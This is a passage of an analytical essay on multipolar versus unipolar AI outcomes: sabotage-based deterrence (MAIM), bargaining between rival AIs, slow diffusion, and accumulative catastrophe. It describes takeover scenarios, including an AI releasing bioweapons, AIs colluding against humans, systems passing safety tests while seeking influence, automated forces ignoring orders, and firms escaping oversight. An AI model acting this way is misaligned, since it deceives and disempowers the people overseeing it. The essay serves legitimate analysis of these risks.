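That result conflicts with a common view in international relations that rivals who know each other's strength are less likely to fight. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein attribute the difference to their assumption that AIs can't bargain. Knowing each other's strength helps rivals agree on a settlement, but when they can't settle, the stronger one mostly learns that it can win.

The simple model's least plausible assumption is perhaps that a completed defence always holds. In Bostrom's example, the leader is six months ahead and takeoff lasts a year, with the crossover to self-driven improvement after nine months. The leader becomes strongly superintelligent at month twelve, and the follower reaches the crossover only at month fifteen. Bostrom thought this would give the leader a decisive strategic advantage. In the simple model, this gap in capability makes no difference, because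 a weak system's defence works as well as a strong one's. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that the shape of takeoff matters again if relative capability affects who wins. It would be surprising if capability had no effect, so their finding that the length of takeoff is irrelevant probably holds only in a special case.

### States that strike first

In that model the follower can't attack until it has finished its own takeoff. A state doesn't have to wait, because it can attack a rival's data centres with hackers or missiles it already has. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang built a theory of deterrence on this in their 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy*. They called it mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the cold-war doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

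*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) restates the argument. A state that alone had superintelligence might develop weapons that made even nuclear deterrence useless. Its rivals couldn't rely on promises that it would use the technology peacefully, and they would also suffer if it lost control of the system. So they would threaten to sabotage any project that seemed close. They could carry out the threat because frontier training needs billions of dollars of chips in data centres that are too large and hot to hide easily underground, security at most laboratories is lax, and the chip supply chain is fragile. If every state expects sabotage, none benefits from trying to gain a monopoly on superintelligence.

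The paper presents this partly as a prediction and partly as a policy. The authors think states will be tempted to sabotage each other anyway, so states should make that temptation less dangerous. They recommend that states discuss which activities would provoke an attack, try mild interference before anything severe, build data centres far from cities and let rivals verify what happens inside. They most want to deter recursive self-improvement with hardly any human involvement.

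Whether sabotage can stop a takeoff depends on how long the takeoff lasts. A rival that needs three months to notice the project, decide and strike can stop a takeoff that lasts a year but not one that lasts a month. David Abecassis, a critic of the proposal, argues that autonomous research might produce superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give months to years, and that states could agree on an earlier threshold if those projections proved wrong.

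In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney breaks the prediction into three claims, with the United States ahead and China responding. He estimates a roughly 70 per cent chance that China expects near-total disempowerment if the United States alone gets superintelligence. If China does expect this, he estimates a 60 per cent chance that its sabotage delays American AI by at least six months. If both happen, he estimates a 60 per cent chance that the United States backs down rather than risking a world war. The probability of all three is therefore about 25 per cent.

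These are one analyst's judgements, and the other 75 per cent includes outcomes without a single winner. Delaney doubts that China would attack, partly because it may expect to catch up quickly, perhaps by stealing American models. The closer the rivals are, the less they need sabotage to prevent a monopoly. Another reason he gives is that even a superintelligence might fail to disable a whole nuclear arsenal, and dozens of surviving warheads would be enough to deter most leaders.

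Deterrence by sabotage also means that a state without a frontier developer could be one of the few actors that decide the outcome. Delaney notes that Russia may have more reason than China to resort to sabotage, because it has little prospect of competing in AI.

### Objections to deterrence by sabotage

Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that a state watching chips and data centres may miss progress that comes from better algorithms. DeepSeek's R1, which cost much less to develop than comparable American models, surprised senior American officials. A state may also see a threat where none exists, for instance if its rival stockpiles chips for an ordinary cloud-computing service. Arnold adds that research is scattered across many laboratories and sites, that rivals may spread false information, and that a spy who can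 monitor a project can usually steal from it too. A government that fears being too late may strike on poor evidence, and its rival, knowing this, may strike first.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, whether or not anyone adopts their proposals. They say inspections and regular talks would reduce the danger, and the threat of sabotage would give states a reason to accept them. This is a fair defence against the charge that their proposals create the danger, but a weaker reason to expect the threat of sabotage to work. A state can't deter a project it can't detect, and inspections need cooperation from the rivals whose distrust made them necessary.

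According to Hendrycks and Khoja, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and a co-author, objects that nuclear deterrence relies on knowing who attacked and on retaliation being certain, and that neither would be true of AI sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM relies on prevention, so a damaged training run stays damaged whoever did it, and the risk of damage deters people in advance. But they also say that early, mild attacks would signal that a line had been crossed. Anonymous sabotage can delay a project, but it is a poor way to bargain, because a government that doesn't know who attacked can't tell whose line it crossed or whom to negotiate with, and it might blame the wrong country.

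Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND raised what may be the hardest objection, which is that a state loses its programme whether it gives in to the threat or ignores it and is attacked, so it may as well keep going and hope no attack comes. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that hardening data centres would be expensive and slow, and that a state that pressed on regardless would reveal its intentions and invite stronger measures. Delaney gives a better answer. If China feared superintelligence enough to attack, it would probably also be willing to limit its own AI in exchange for an American slowdown. Stopping then does a state much less harm than an attack would, because its rival stops too, so the threat works better as part of an agreement than on its own.

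Without an agreement, the rivals could escalate. Delaney lists actions China might take, from cyberattacks through hired saboteurs, the assassination of researchers and missile strikes to high-altitude nuclear explosions that would destroy electronics across the United States. Rehman and colleagues worry that bad intelligence could lead to premature attacks. Hendrycks and Khoja think a graduated series of steps, understood in advance, would give both sides time to stop. It might, but AI infrastructure also supports the economy and the armed forces, so the country attacked might mistake a limited strike for the start of a war.

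Developers could also move training underground or spread it over many sites. Delaney counts this against the theory but observes that computing is still centralised, and that rebuilding it would take the leader time, during which its rival could catch up. An attacker might not need to destroy anything, because planting a hidden flaw in a model, or merely claiming to have done so, might make the owner hesitate to trust that model with weapons. The objection is mostly about the future, and it will become stronger if developers learn to train frontier models with fewer chips or at scattered sites.

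### Whether rival AIs would check one another

Several developers might finish takeoff, and their AI systems might start to act for themselves. Millidge (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, expects that coalitions of AIs could then restrain a system that tried to dominate, much as states have combined against a rising power. He also expects dangers from competition, which could erode the AIs' values, and from failures to coordinate. Whether a coalition succeeds depends partly on whether cyberattack is easier than defence, because members can't help each other much if the leader can disable them one by one.

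The systems might prefer to bargain, because fighting wastes resources. For example, two AIs might dispute resources worth 100. If they fought, the leader would win with probability 0.7, and each side would use up resources worth 10. Fighting is therefore worth 60 to the leader (0.7 × 100 − 10) and 20 to the follower, so both would do better with any settlement that gave the leader between 60 and 80. They agree on 70. A year later the leader has grown stronger and would win with probability 0.9. Fighting is now worth 80 to it, so it has a reason to break the agreement. A follower that foresees this may prefer to fight at once, while fighting is still worth 20 to it.

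The political scientist James Fearon described this commitment problem in 1995. He also described a second obstacle to bargaining, that each side has private information about its strength and a motive to misrepresent it. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein leave bargaining out of their model because they think both problems would apply to AIs. That reasoning holds for systems that resemble states, but AIs might be able to read each other's code, or jointly build a third system that both trust to enforce the terms. If they could, the follower would have much less reason to fight early, and AIs might routinely reach agreements that governments can't.

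That would not necessarily be good for people. The ability to make binding agreements would help AIs stop a would-be dominator, but it would help them just as much to divide the world among themselves and leave humans out. The agents that attacked Hugging Face cooperated, but they all came from one developer, so the case is weak evidence about whether systems built by competitors would cooperate.

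Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest that humans might keep some influence as junior members of a coalition, as small states do when larger ones want their votes, trade or territory. Humans would start with a lot to offer because they run the power stations, chip factories and courts. If machines took over that work, humans would be in the position of the follower in the example, and the stronger side would have less reason each year to honour the settlement. A system that valued human welfare could insist on a share for humans in any agreement. One such system with real bargaining power would probably protect people better than a dozen rivals that were merely suspicious of each other.

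### From several powers to one

Even if takeoff ends with several powers, a single one might emerge later. Much of the chapter on multipolar outcomes in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* concerns how people would live in them. If owners can copy digital workers at will, competition pushes wages down towards the cost of running one more copy, and humans who own no capital can't live on that. But Bostrom also describes two ways the rivals could give way to a single power. A second technological leap could give one of them the advantage that nobody gained from the first. Or a group of copies with the same goals could outgrow its competitors, because its members don't need to supervise or bribe each other as the staff of a human organisation do.

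His third route is a treaty. Bostrom calls a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level a "singleton", and says a democratic world government could be one. If the United States and China set up a body that controlled all advanced AI and could overrule them both, the world would have a single decisive power even though neither country had defeated the other. Companies could merge in a similar way. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious project, and start assisting it, if that project came close to building human-level AI before OpenAI did.

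*Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* treats states as the players and argues that a period in which their relative power shifts dramatically can't last long, because it is implausible that several groups would each hold a decisive strategic advantage in turn without any of them using it to entrench itself. On this account, the period ends with one power, several powers or a catastrophe. The argument implies that somebody would probably bring the period to an end, but not necessarily by conquest.

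An agreement between close rivals has to solve the commitment problem first. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* considers a deal that would ban some dangerous uses, require tests before release, limit how fast AI can automate AI research and let the two countries pause development together. China has less reason to sign the more it expects the United States to hold back Chinese AI in the long run, whatever China signs. The article therefore proposes that the United States lift its restrictions in exchange for both countries keeping to an agreed pace of AI development.

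Lifting them would also narrow the gap between the two countries, which makes cheating more tempting for each, since a small secret advance could put it in front. For this reason, Delaney thinks a stable arrangement depends on verification. A treaty strong enough to remove the temptation would need inspectors that neither government could deceive or overrule. If those inspectors relied on AI, whoever trained it could become the single power the treaty was supposed to prevent.

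## The case that AI spreads too widely for one actor to dominate

A developer far ahead of everyone else could still fail to dominate them if the rest of the world was also getting stronger, or if the technology took decades to have much effect. People who expect AI to spread widely rely on one of these possibilities. Some think the ability to build strong AI will spread quickly, so many actors will have it. Others think the use of AI will spread slowly, so people and institutions will have time to respond. The two views can sound contradictory, but both are reasons to doubt that one actor will dominate, and they need different evidence.

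### Innovation in many small pieces

Robin Hanson made an early version of this case in his 2008 exchange with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He argued that most innovation consists of many small improvements, which different firms find and then sell, license or copy. A firm with one excellent tool still depends on others for everything else it uses.

Robin Hanson asked his readers to imagine a company called UberTool, which claims to have found a set of tools so good at improving one another that it will soon outgrow the world economy. The closest real case he could think of was Douglas Engelbart's laboratory in California, which developed the computer mouse and an early form of hypertext in the 1960s and deliberately used its own tools to build better ones. The laboratory never got far ahead of its rivals, and its ideas changed computing largely after other organisations, such as Xerox and Apple, adopted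 them over the next two decades.

Luck separates firms less when progress consists of many small improvements. Suppose there are N equally useful improvements, and each of two firms has a 50 per cent chance of finding each one. The typical gap between the firms (one standard deviation) is then √(2/N) of what an average firm finds. With eight improvements, the gap is half of an average firm's total. With 20,000, it is one per cent, and it shrinks further if the firms can copy from each other.

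Some improvements are much more useful than others. The transformer, the neural-network design behind nearly all language models, which Google researchers published in 2017, was worth more than thousands of minor adjustments. Hanson has replied to this kind of objection that citations are about as unevenly distributed in one research field as in another, so there is no special reason to expect bigger leaps in AI. This evidence is rather indirect, since citations measure how much attention a paper gets, and a single large leap at the right moment might be enough for one actor to dominate. Google published the transformer, but a company that made a comparable discovery today might well keep it secret.

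Language models have partly borne out what both Hanson and Yudkowsky expected. Hanson thought that an AI would need a large stock of knowledge, collected piece by piece, while Yudkowsky put more weight on a powerful general design. The models combine a fairly simple design with an enormous amount of human writing. One model now does work that used to need dozens of separate programs, which supports Yudkowsky's view, but the fact that several companies make such models favours Hanson's.

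His argument about trade has a gap, though, because firms that buy access to an AI model still depend on its developer.

### General ability without a general agent

K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, questioned whether there would be a single powerful agent. His report *Reframing Superintelligence*, which Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute published in 2019, describes what he calls comprehensive AI services. A translation service, for example, takes in a text, returns a translation and stops. Its task, time and resources are limited, and it doesn't need plans of its own. Drexler's central idea is that developing new services can itself be a service. When someone needs a task done that no existing service can do, the system builds one that can. The collection as a whole is then as general as any single mind could be, even though no individual service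 is that general.

Drexler accepted that AI would speed up AI research, but he described a feedback loop spread across an industry rather than contained in a machine that rewrites itself. One service might propose algorithms, another test them and a third train the resulting models, while people decided what to build.

But customers may not be content with bounded services. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that a system that acts for itself will usually beat one that only advises, partly because it can choose what information to collect and doesn't have to wait for a human at each step. Developers now sell agents that work through long tasks unaided, so the market has moved some way from Drexler's picture. His picture still partly fits, since most of these agents do one job for one customer and then stop.

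Drexler's model also leaves open who owns the services. One company could own all of them and refuse to serve anyone it wanted to weaken. If Drexler is right, there is less reason to fear an AI system with ambitions of its own, but a small group of people running such a company could be no less dangerous.

*Distributional AGI Safety* (December 2025), by Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind, takes up a similar idea. It suggests that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do whatever people can do, might first appear as a patchwork of agents, none of which is generally intelligent. Running the most capable model on every task is expensive, so firms have a reason to use cheaper specialised agents that delegate work to each other. For example, three agents could together do a job that none of them could do alone, with one searching the scientific literature,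 another running the statistics, and a third hiring the other two and checking their bills.

If that happened, safety tests of each model might find nothing alarming, and the group might become generally capable without anyone noticing. The paper therefore proposes supervising the markets where agents deal with one another, for instance by controlling which agents can enter, tracking their reputations and keeping auditable records.

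Many different agents may still come from a few developers, as in the attack on Hugging Face. If most agents in a market ran on the same two or three models, the developers of those models could alter or withdraw them, and the agents would share the models' flaws.

### Between an invention and its effects

The best-known case for slow effects is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a long essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They consider AI important enough to compare it to electricity, but they call it "normal" because they expect it to affect society over decades, through the same slow process as earlier general-purpose technologies. They divide that process into four stages.

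| Stage | What happens | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers develop new methods, such as large language models | The cost of computing, and researchers' tendency to crowd around popular ideas |
| Innovation | Companies turn the methods into products | Costly errors in real use, and knowledge that organisations have never written down |
| Adoption | A person, team or firm decides to use a product | The time people need to learn it and change how they work |
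| Diffusion | Use spreads through society | Changes to the structure of firms, to norms and to laws |

Diffusion in this scheme is the spread of use, not of the ability to build or run AI.

The gap between the first two stages is easiest to see in driving. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned to play chess better than any human within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software allowed more driving, which produced more data for improving the software. The process took more than two decades because nobody could safely let poor driving software practice on the road millions of times.

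Narayanan and Kapoor give an example from medicine of a company getting the second stage wrong. Epic, a hospital software company, sold a tool for predicting sepsis that had done well in the company's own tests. In use, it missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing the tool was partly detecting diagnoses doctors had already made. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to keep AI out of their most consequential decisions until it has worked reliably in less consequential ones.

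*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a response from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, argues that Narayanan and Kapoor studied the most cautious adopters, whereas the most aggressive ones will set the pace. Doctors, for example, started consulting language models on their phones without needing their hospitals' approval. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor answer that figures for doctors' use of AI include tasks like typing up dictated notes, and that access to a tool is little evidence of how much people use it, or for what.

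Each side seems right about the adopters it has in mind. The typical hospital matters more than the boldest doctor in determining when AI will raise productivity across the health service, but a few fast adopters could be enough for one actor to dominate the others. The AI Futures Project names the AI laboratories, the government and the armed forces as fast adopters. The Knight essay leaves out military AI because it involves classified capabilities and needs a separate analysis. That is reasonable for an essay about the economy, but it means the essay can't rule out a decisive strategic advantage, since most ways of turning a lead into domination involve armed force.

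Narayanan and Kapoor have another reason to doubt that an AI could overpower everyone. They think the important thing is power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, and that humans have always gained it by using tools. They see no useful sense in which AI would be more intelligent than people using AI. As a test, they predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading others to act against their own interests.

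The AI Futures Project sees no reason why human performance should be the limit in such fields. In forecasting, talented amateurs overtook professional pundits, and teams and better statistical methods then overtook the amateurs. Narayanan and Kapoor reply in their guide that this supports their own view, because the improvements came from training and tools rather than biology. But their reply works only if people have tools roughly as good as those they compete against. A government using last year's public model against a company's best internal one also has AI's help, but it might still lose.

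The two sides also draw opposite conclusions about how many actors should have AI. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose nonproliferation, the attempt to keep powerful AI in few hands, because it concentrates power and creates a few points of failure for society. They would rather make society more resilient, through measures such as better computer security and screening of orders for dangerous biological materials. The AI Futures Project doubts that spreading a technology makes it easier for governments to react to surprises. It asks whether a state could tighten sanctions on terrorists more easily with a few large banks or with thousands of cryptocurrencies. Sanctions would clearly be easier to tighten with a few banks, though the answer might be different if one of the banks were the threat.

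### Fast progress inside a slow economy

Narayanan and Kapoor claim that their argument holds however fast AI methods improve, because AI's benefits and risks come mainly from deployment. This is plausible for hospitals or law firms, but it doesn't follow that a developer has to wait for them. The AI Futures Project points out that concerns about slow diffusion are much weaker when a company uses its AI to do AI research. Laboratories face little regulation, their staff are unusually good at using AI, and they can try a new model as soon as it is trained. Slow adoption elsewhere may even leave outsiders in a weaker position when the company decides to deploy what it has.

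Slow adoption outside a company prevents fast progress inside it only if the company needs something from outside. Narayanan and Kapoor think it does, because they see the obstacles to both building and deploying powerful AI as largely outside the AI system, where it can't remove them by improving its own design. To become generally capable, they think, it would have to learn from real tasks, which take time.

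A simple formula shows how much depends on this. Suppose that a fraction f of the work on each new system has to proceed at the old speed, because it depends on customers, laboratory trials or machinery, while AI does the rest s times as fast. The whole process then speeds up by a factor of

1 / (f + (1 − f)/s).

If half of the work depends on the outside world and the rest becomes 100 times faster, overall progress only about doubles. If a tenth depends on the outside world, progress speeds up about nine times, and if a hundredth does, about fifty times.

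For self-driving cars, f was evidently large. It is probably much smaller for research on AI software, because most experiments run on the company's own computers. The supply of chips limits those experiments, but that is a separate constraint. Nobody knows whether a system that became superb at AI research in this way would also be good at running a factory or a war, or would have to learn each slowly, as the cars did.

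The AI Futures Project expects such an AI to learn fast. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the two decades of work on self-driving cars reflect how inefficiently present AI learns from data, and an AI researcher could work on that problem. A reader who has taught people to ride motorcycles objected in the comments that learners may already have most of the necessary skills from evolution and only need to connect them to a new machine. If so, the teenagers' few months leave out a long evolutionary preparation and are a poor guide to how little data an AI might need.

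Narayanan and Kapoor concede in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and is more likely to be wrong if somebody achieves recursive self-improvement. So even good evidence of slow adoption isn't enough on its own to answer someone who expects rapid progress in a laboratory.

In a 2025 article for the research organisation Epoch AI, Matthew Barnett and Ege Erdil argued that most of the value of AI will come from automating ordinary work across the economy rather than from automating research. They wrote that research and development contributes less to economic growth than many people assume, and that much growth comes from having more equipment and labour. In a standard growth model where wages make up 60 per cent of national income, ten times as many workers would produce about four times as much (10^0.6) with the same machines, and ten times as much with ten times as many machines.

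Their second argument bears more directly on the number of actors. Besides reasoning abstractly, researchers handle equipment, coordinate with colleagues and carry out projects over months. An AI that could do all of that could probably do many other jobs too, so by the time AI had fully automated research, it would have spread through much of the economy, and everyone would have seen it coming.

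This is a good argument about most sciences, but AI research may be an exception because more of it consists of writing code and analysing results on a computer. An activity can also affect who holds power even if it is a small part of a country's economy, as the Manhattan Project was in the United States.

The argument is stronger as a claim about incentives. A company with a fixed number of chips can use them for its own research or rent them to customers. If automating ordinary work is worth as much as Barnett and Erdil think, every chip the company keeps for research costs it a lot of income, and investors may not accept that for long. Alexander instead expects companies to hold back their best models during an intelligence explosion. A company would presumably do so if it believed superintelligence was a year away, but it would need the income from customers if it expected to wait ten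 years.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, at least about the near future. In November 2025 they published a joint essay, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, by Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues. They agreed that AI will remain a normal technology until there is "strong AGI", and that things will not be normal at all if somebody develops and deploys it within a decade. By strong AGI they mean systems that can learn, adapt and cooperate at least as well as the best humans, and do virtually everything humans do faster and more cheaply. Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, gave 2030, 2035 and 2033 respectively as the years by which they thought strong AGI was as likely as not to exist. Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to take much longer, because they think no laboratory can produce it without interacting with the real world for a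 long time.

Both sides thought AI might beat human experts on all the usual benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 and still be unable to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029. High benchmark scores therefore don't show which side is right. Better evidence would be how fast a company's internal systems improve and how much of that improvement depends on experience with customers.

Outsiders will not have that information unless companies provide it. Kapoor and colleagues agree that a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous and that governments should watch for one. Someone certain that slow diffusion would protect society would have little reason to sign that statement.

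### Whether everyone else stands still

In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, accepts for the sake of argument that superintelligence might arrive on the schedule of *AI 2027*. He argues that the scenario lets the leading AI gain godlike powers while everyone else's ability to defend themselves stays roughly the same. The scenario also includes cures for cancer and ageing by 2029, and Buterin thinks a world with such medicine would have better defences too.

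In the scenario's worse ending, an AI called Consensus-1 comes to control the world. In 2030 it releases a dozen biological weapons, which spread quietly through the major cities until a chemical spray sets them off. Most people die within hours, and drones kill the survivors.

Buterin lists defences that people are already developing. Filters, ventilation and ultraviolet lamps might cut the spread of airborne disease to a quarter. Sensors that tell people within hours that they are infected might cut it to a third of what remained, and modest improvements to the immune system might reduce it by a further factor of 1.5. Together these would reduce spread by a factor of 18, and he gives a range of 10 to 20. An outbreak dies out if each infected person infects fewer than one other on average. Measles is one of the most contagious diseases known, and each case infects about 12 to 18 people in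 a population without immunity, so a 20-fold reduction would stop it but a 10-fold reduction would not quite be enough. The estimates are Buterin's rough guesses, and an AI that designed a pathogen would presumably try to get around known defences.

He adds that machines that continuously read the genetic material in the air could detect an unknown virus before it reached everyone. If the strongest AI can cover the prairies with factories by 2030, he argues, the second-strongest can put some lamps and filters into buildings. He admits that none of this would stop mosquito-sized killer drones or mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of the usual biological molecules), but he thinks such weapons can't achieve a sudden and complete victory. His argument doesn't need the defences to be perfect, because an AI that is already powerful has a lot to lose, and a good chance that its attack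 would partly fail might deter it.

Buterin names three conditions for this to work. Local authorities that the leading AI does not control must run physical security. The leading AI must be unable to disable their defences by hacking them. And it must not control information so completely that nobody wants to defend themselves.

He thinks many people give up on the second condition too easily. An attacker who alone has a superhuman bug-finder will find many holes, but if developers have such tools too, they can find the holes before releasing the software. He expects defenders to have the advantage in the end, at least for the limited amount of code that people's lives depend on. His evidence is weak, since it is a chart of falling error rates in carefully written software, taken from a survey that an AI research tool compiled. His better argument starts from the scenario's hundred million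 superintelligent copies, each thinking 2,400 times as fast as a human. If they couldn't produce secure code, superintelligence would be much weaker than the scenario assumes.

For the third condition, Buterin wants everyone to have an AI that runs on their own device and is loyal to them. A person facing a superhuman persuader would then have help from an AI analyst only slightly less capable than the persuader. He admits that equipping the whole population within a few years would be very difficult, so he suggests starting with politicians, officials and the staff of important companies.

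Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, conceded that the real events would probably be messier than his scenario, and more like a war than a clean strike. But he denied that there would be a second-strongest AI to install defences such as the lamps. In the scenario's worse ending, nobody learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone. The leading American company absorbs its competitors or drives them out of business during 2028, and its Chinese rival's AI is just as untrustworthy. So almost everyone who could build them would be relying on AIs whose goals conflicted with those defences.

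He also thought that good computer security would not be enough. Even if France had a power grid that no AI could hack, it would still face an army of robots and drones built in the United States and China. Buterin's defences might therefore prevent a sudden massacre but still leave the leading AI in control. In the terms of the EA Forum entry on decisive strategic advantage, they protect better against destruction than against domination.

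Commenters on Kokotajlo's post disagreed about how far behind a defender can safely be. Kokotajlo thought a friendly AI six months behind would probably lose, since the stronger AI could think of a strategy the friendly one had missed or undermine its work. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of one another, but he expected a company that worked to make its AI trustworthy to fall further behind than that. Tom Davidson thought six months was acceptable, because both an AI takeover and large construction projects would take years. If the attacker needs two years to build its robots, a defender who starts six months later has eighteen months to prepare. The argument depends on how much of the contest takes place in the physical world, where construction is slow, and how much in software and politics, where the defender may have less time.

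Eliezer Yudkowsky doubted that people would build defences even when they could. Some users had developed delusions in long conversations with chatbots, and he asked why no one had built an AI to talk them out of it. This example shows that defences don't appear automatically once the technology for them exists, but not that governments would neglect an obvious threat to their own survival. His other example, that the Covid-19 pandemic didn't end risky virus research, gives more reason to worry that they would.

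Other replies concerned the AI systems themselves. The researcher Abram Demski pointed out that even hundreds of leading AI companies would probably train their systems by similar methods on similar data. Lukas Finnveden, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, added that several untrustworthy superintelligences might work together against humanity.

Davidson asked why such AIs would always make deals with each other and never with people. One AI that accepted a human offer could expose all the rest, and humans have courts and contracts that make their promises more credible. Another commenter, Thane Ruthenis, replied that people couldn't enforce a deal with a superintelligence, which would break it once people were no longer useful. Finnveden favoured making offers but didn't expect them to work reliably. He doubted humans would offer enough, and thought that once AIs were capable enough, people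 could no longer judge which one was telling the truth about the others.

Buterin's essay is more persuasive as advice than as a forecast. He writes that defence is unrealistic precisely when one actor gets far ahead of everyone else, which is what his opponents predict, so he wants to prevent it. He recommends wide access to AI, including open-weight models, and thinks American companies should stop treating victory over China as a source of safety. He would also slow down the most advanced AI, perhaps through a hardware treaty, and insists that the slowdown apply to the armed forces, which he regards as the main source of danger.

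Kokotajlo agreed that hostility to open-source AI becomes riskier if Buterin is right, and that there are alternatives to building one dominant AI and hoping it is trustworthy. He prefers international control of AI development, because he thinks that attack generally beats defence in this field and that the most powerful AIs must be trustworthy whatever the weaker ones are like. Davidson took Buterin's argument as a reason not to merge the leading projects into one. If only one laboratory learns to make its AI trustworthy, he would prefer it to still be a separate company when the others discover that their AIs are untrustworthy.

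## Catastrophe produced by many actors together

Even if no actor can dominate the others, people could still lose control of their institutions, or their lives, through what thousands of companies, governments and users do for ordinary reasons.

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A decisive risk is the risk of an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligent AI turning the world's resources to some goal of its own. One AI causes the damage, reaching almost every system quickly and without resistance. An accumulative risk comes from smaller disruptions by many AI systems, each damaging some part of the economy, politics or the armed forces. The damage spreads through the links between those parts and builds up, weakening the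 systems people depend on until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

Weakening a society can make it much more likely to collapse, even if the shocks it faces stay the same. Suppose a healthy society could survive any shock except one that comes once in a thousand years, while a weakened society would also collapse under one that comes once in fifty. Over twenty years, the chance of collapse would be 2 per cent for the healthy society and 33 per cent for the weakened one.

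Kasirzadeh's scenario is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, personalised propaganda has ruined public debate, and criminals hack networked refrigerators and mirrors to steal people's identities. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out among people who no longer trust any news source, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

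The scenario relies on a fairly decisive event, since an attack that blacked out three continents would be a disaster for a healthy society too. The accumulative part is the claim that nobody recovers from it. To the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity, Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected, as Covid-19 showed. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can reach everywhere, but most economies were growing again the following year, so it does little to show that the damage would be permanent.

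Accumulative risk doesn't require many developers either. In the 2040 scenario, a few conglomerates own most of the AI, and the many actors are the systems they sell and the people who use those systems.

### How competition moves decisions from people to AI

Paul Christiano described a slow catastrophe of this sort in *What failure looks like* (2019). AI trained by trial and error gets good at whatever its owners can measure quickly. An AI trained to reduce reported crime can do so by preventing crime or by discouraging people from reporting it, and one trained to raise a company's profit can do so by serving customers or by manipulating them.

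For a while people notice such failures and choose better measures or ban the abuse. As the systems grow more complicated, people need AI to find the faults, and they have to train that AI on something measurable too. Reformers sense that something is wrong but can't say what to change, and a state that slows down falls behind economically and militarily. People really are getting richer, so even experts disagree about whether there is a problem.

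*Critiquing "What failure looks like"* doubts that this is likely enough to worry about. The story assumes that machine learning favors easily measured goals over others much more than human institutions do. Current language models follow vague requests better than that assumption suggests, but developers train them partly on people's ratings, which are also a measure. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update within days because the chatbot had become excessively flattering, partly from training on users' approval. The quick reversal fits the early stage of Christiano's story, when people can still see and fix such faults.

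In the second half of the story, some trained systems seek influence for themselves. Tests for good behaviour don't reveal them, because passing helps them gain influence. They do useful work until a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack leaves people unable to recover from a widespread failure of automation. At that point they have more to gain from the aftermath of such a failure than from cooperating, and many may stop cooperating at the same time. Christiano also imagines a quieter ending, in which military leaders issue an order and the automated forces ignore it.

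He says the story depends on AI being in fairly broad use, which he thinks becomes less likely the faster takeoff is. In a fast enough takeoff, much the same problems would arise inside one laboratory. His talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* describes the most likely danger as a world in which very few humans understand the most important domains, and that could happen with one developer or many.

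Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, emphasizes competition in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). A robust agent-agnostic process tends to continue whichever actors carry out its steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up, and it makes little difference who walks in front. He thinks competition to produce more, faster, works the same way. If one company refuses to automate, its competitors take its customers, so making that company or its AI safe doesn't change where the economy is heading.

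### One chain of automated companies

Critch's main example, the production web, comes in several versions with the roles rearranged. It starts when software companies sell an assistant that reads a firm's accounts and messages and recommends decisions. If a cement maker's managers refused to use it, they might take a week to agree on a price that their competitors settle in an hour. They would lose contracts until they adopted it, and before long the software would be directing the staff.

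The board could insist that people approve all large decisions. But by this time, automated firms in materials, construction and utilities are trading mostly with one another, faster than any human can, so directors who slow their company down cost the shareholders money. Later, the directors can't tell whether the company is serving people or merely keeping them content.

Banks and auditors could monitor the companies by tracking their payments. In one version of the scenario, the companies find banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, which leave auditors little to examine. In another, the banks automate themselves to keep the companies' business. In both versions, people lose track of what the companies are doing.

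Regulators could demand detailed reports, and they do in the version with automated banks. Some countries then offer looser rules, attract the companies and grow quickly, while stricter countries relax their own rules or fall behind. Courts could punish harm, but the companies sell excellent goods very cheaply, so competition law based on harm to consumers gives the courts no grounds to act.

By the time governments agree that they should close the companies by force, the factories are well defended and supply people's basic needs. A shutdown would mean something like a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them, so the governments don't attempt it. The companies no longer need human goodwill, and their production gradually uses up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need.

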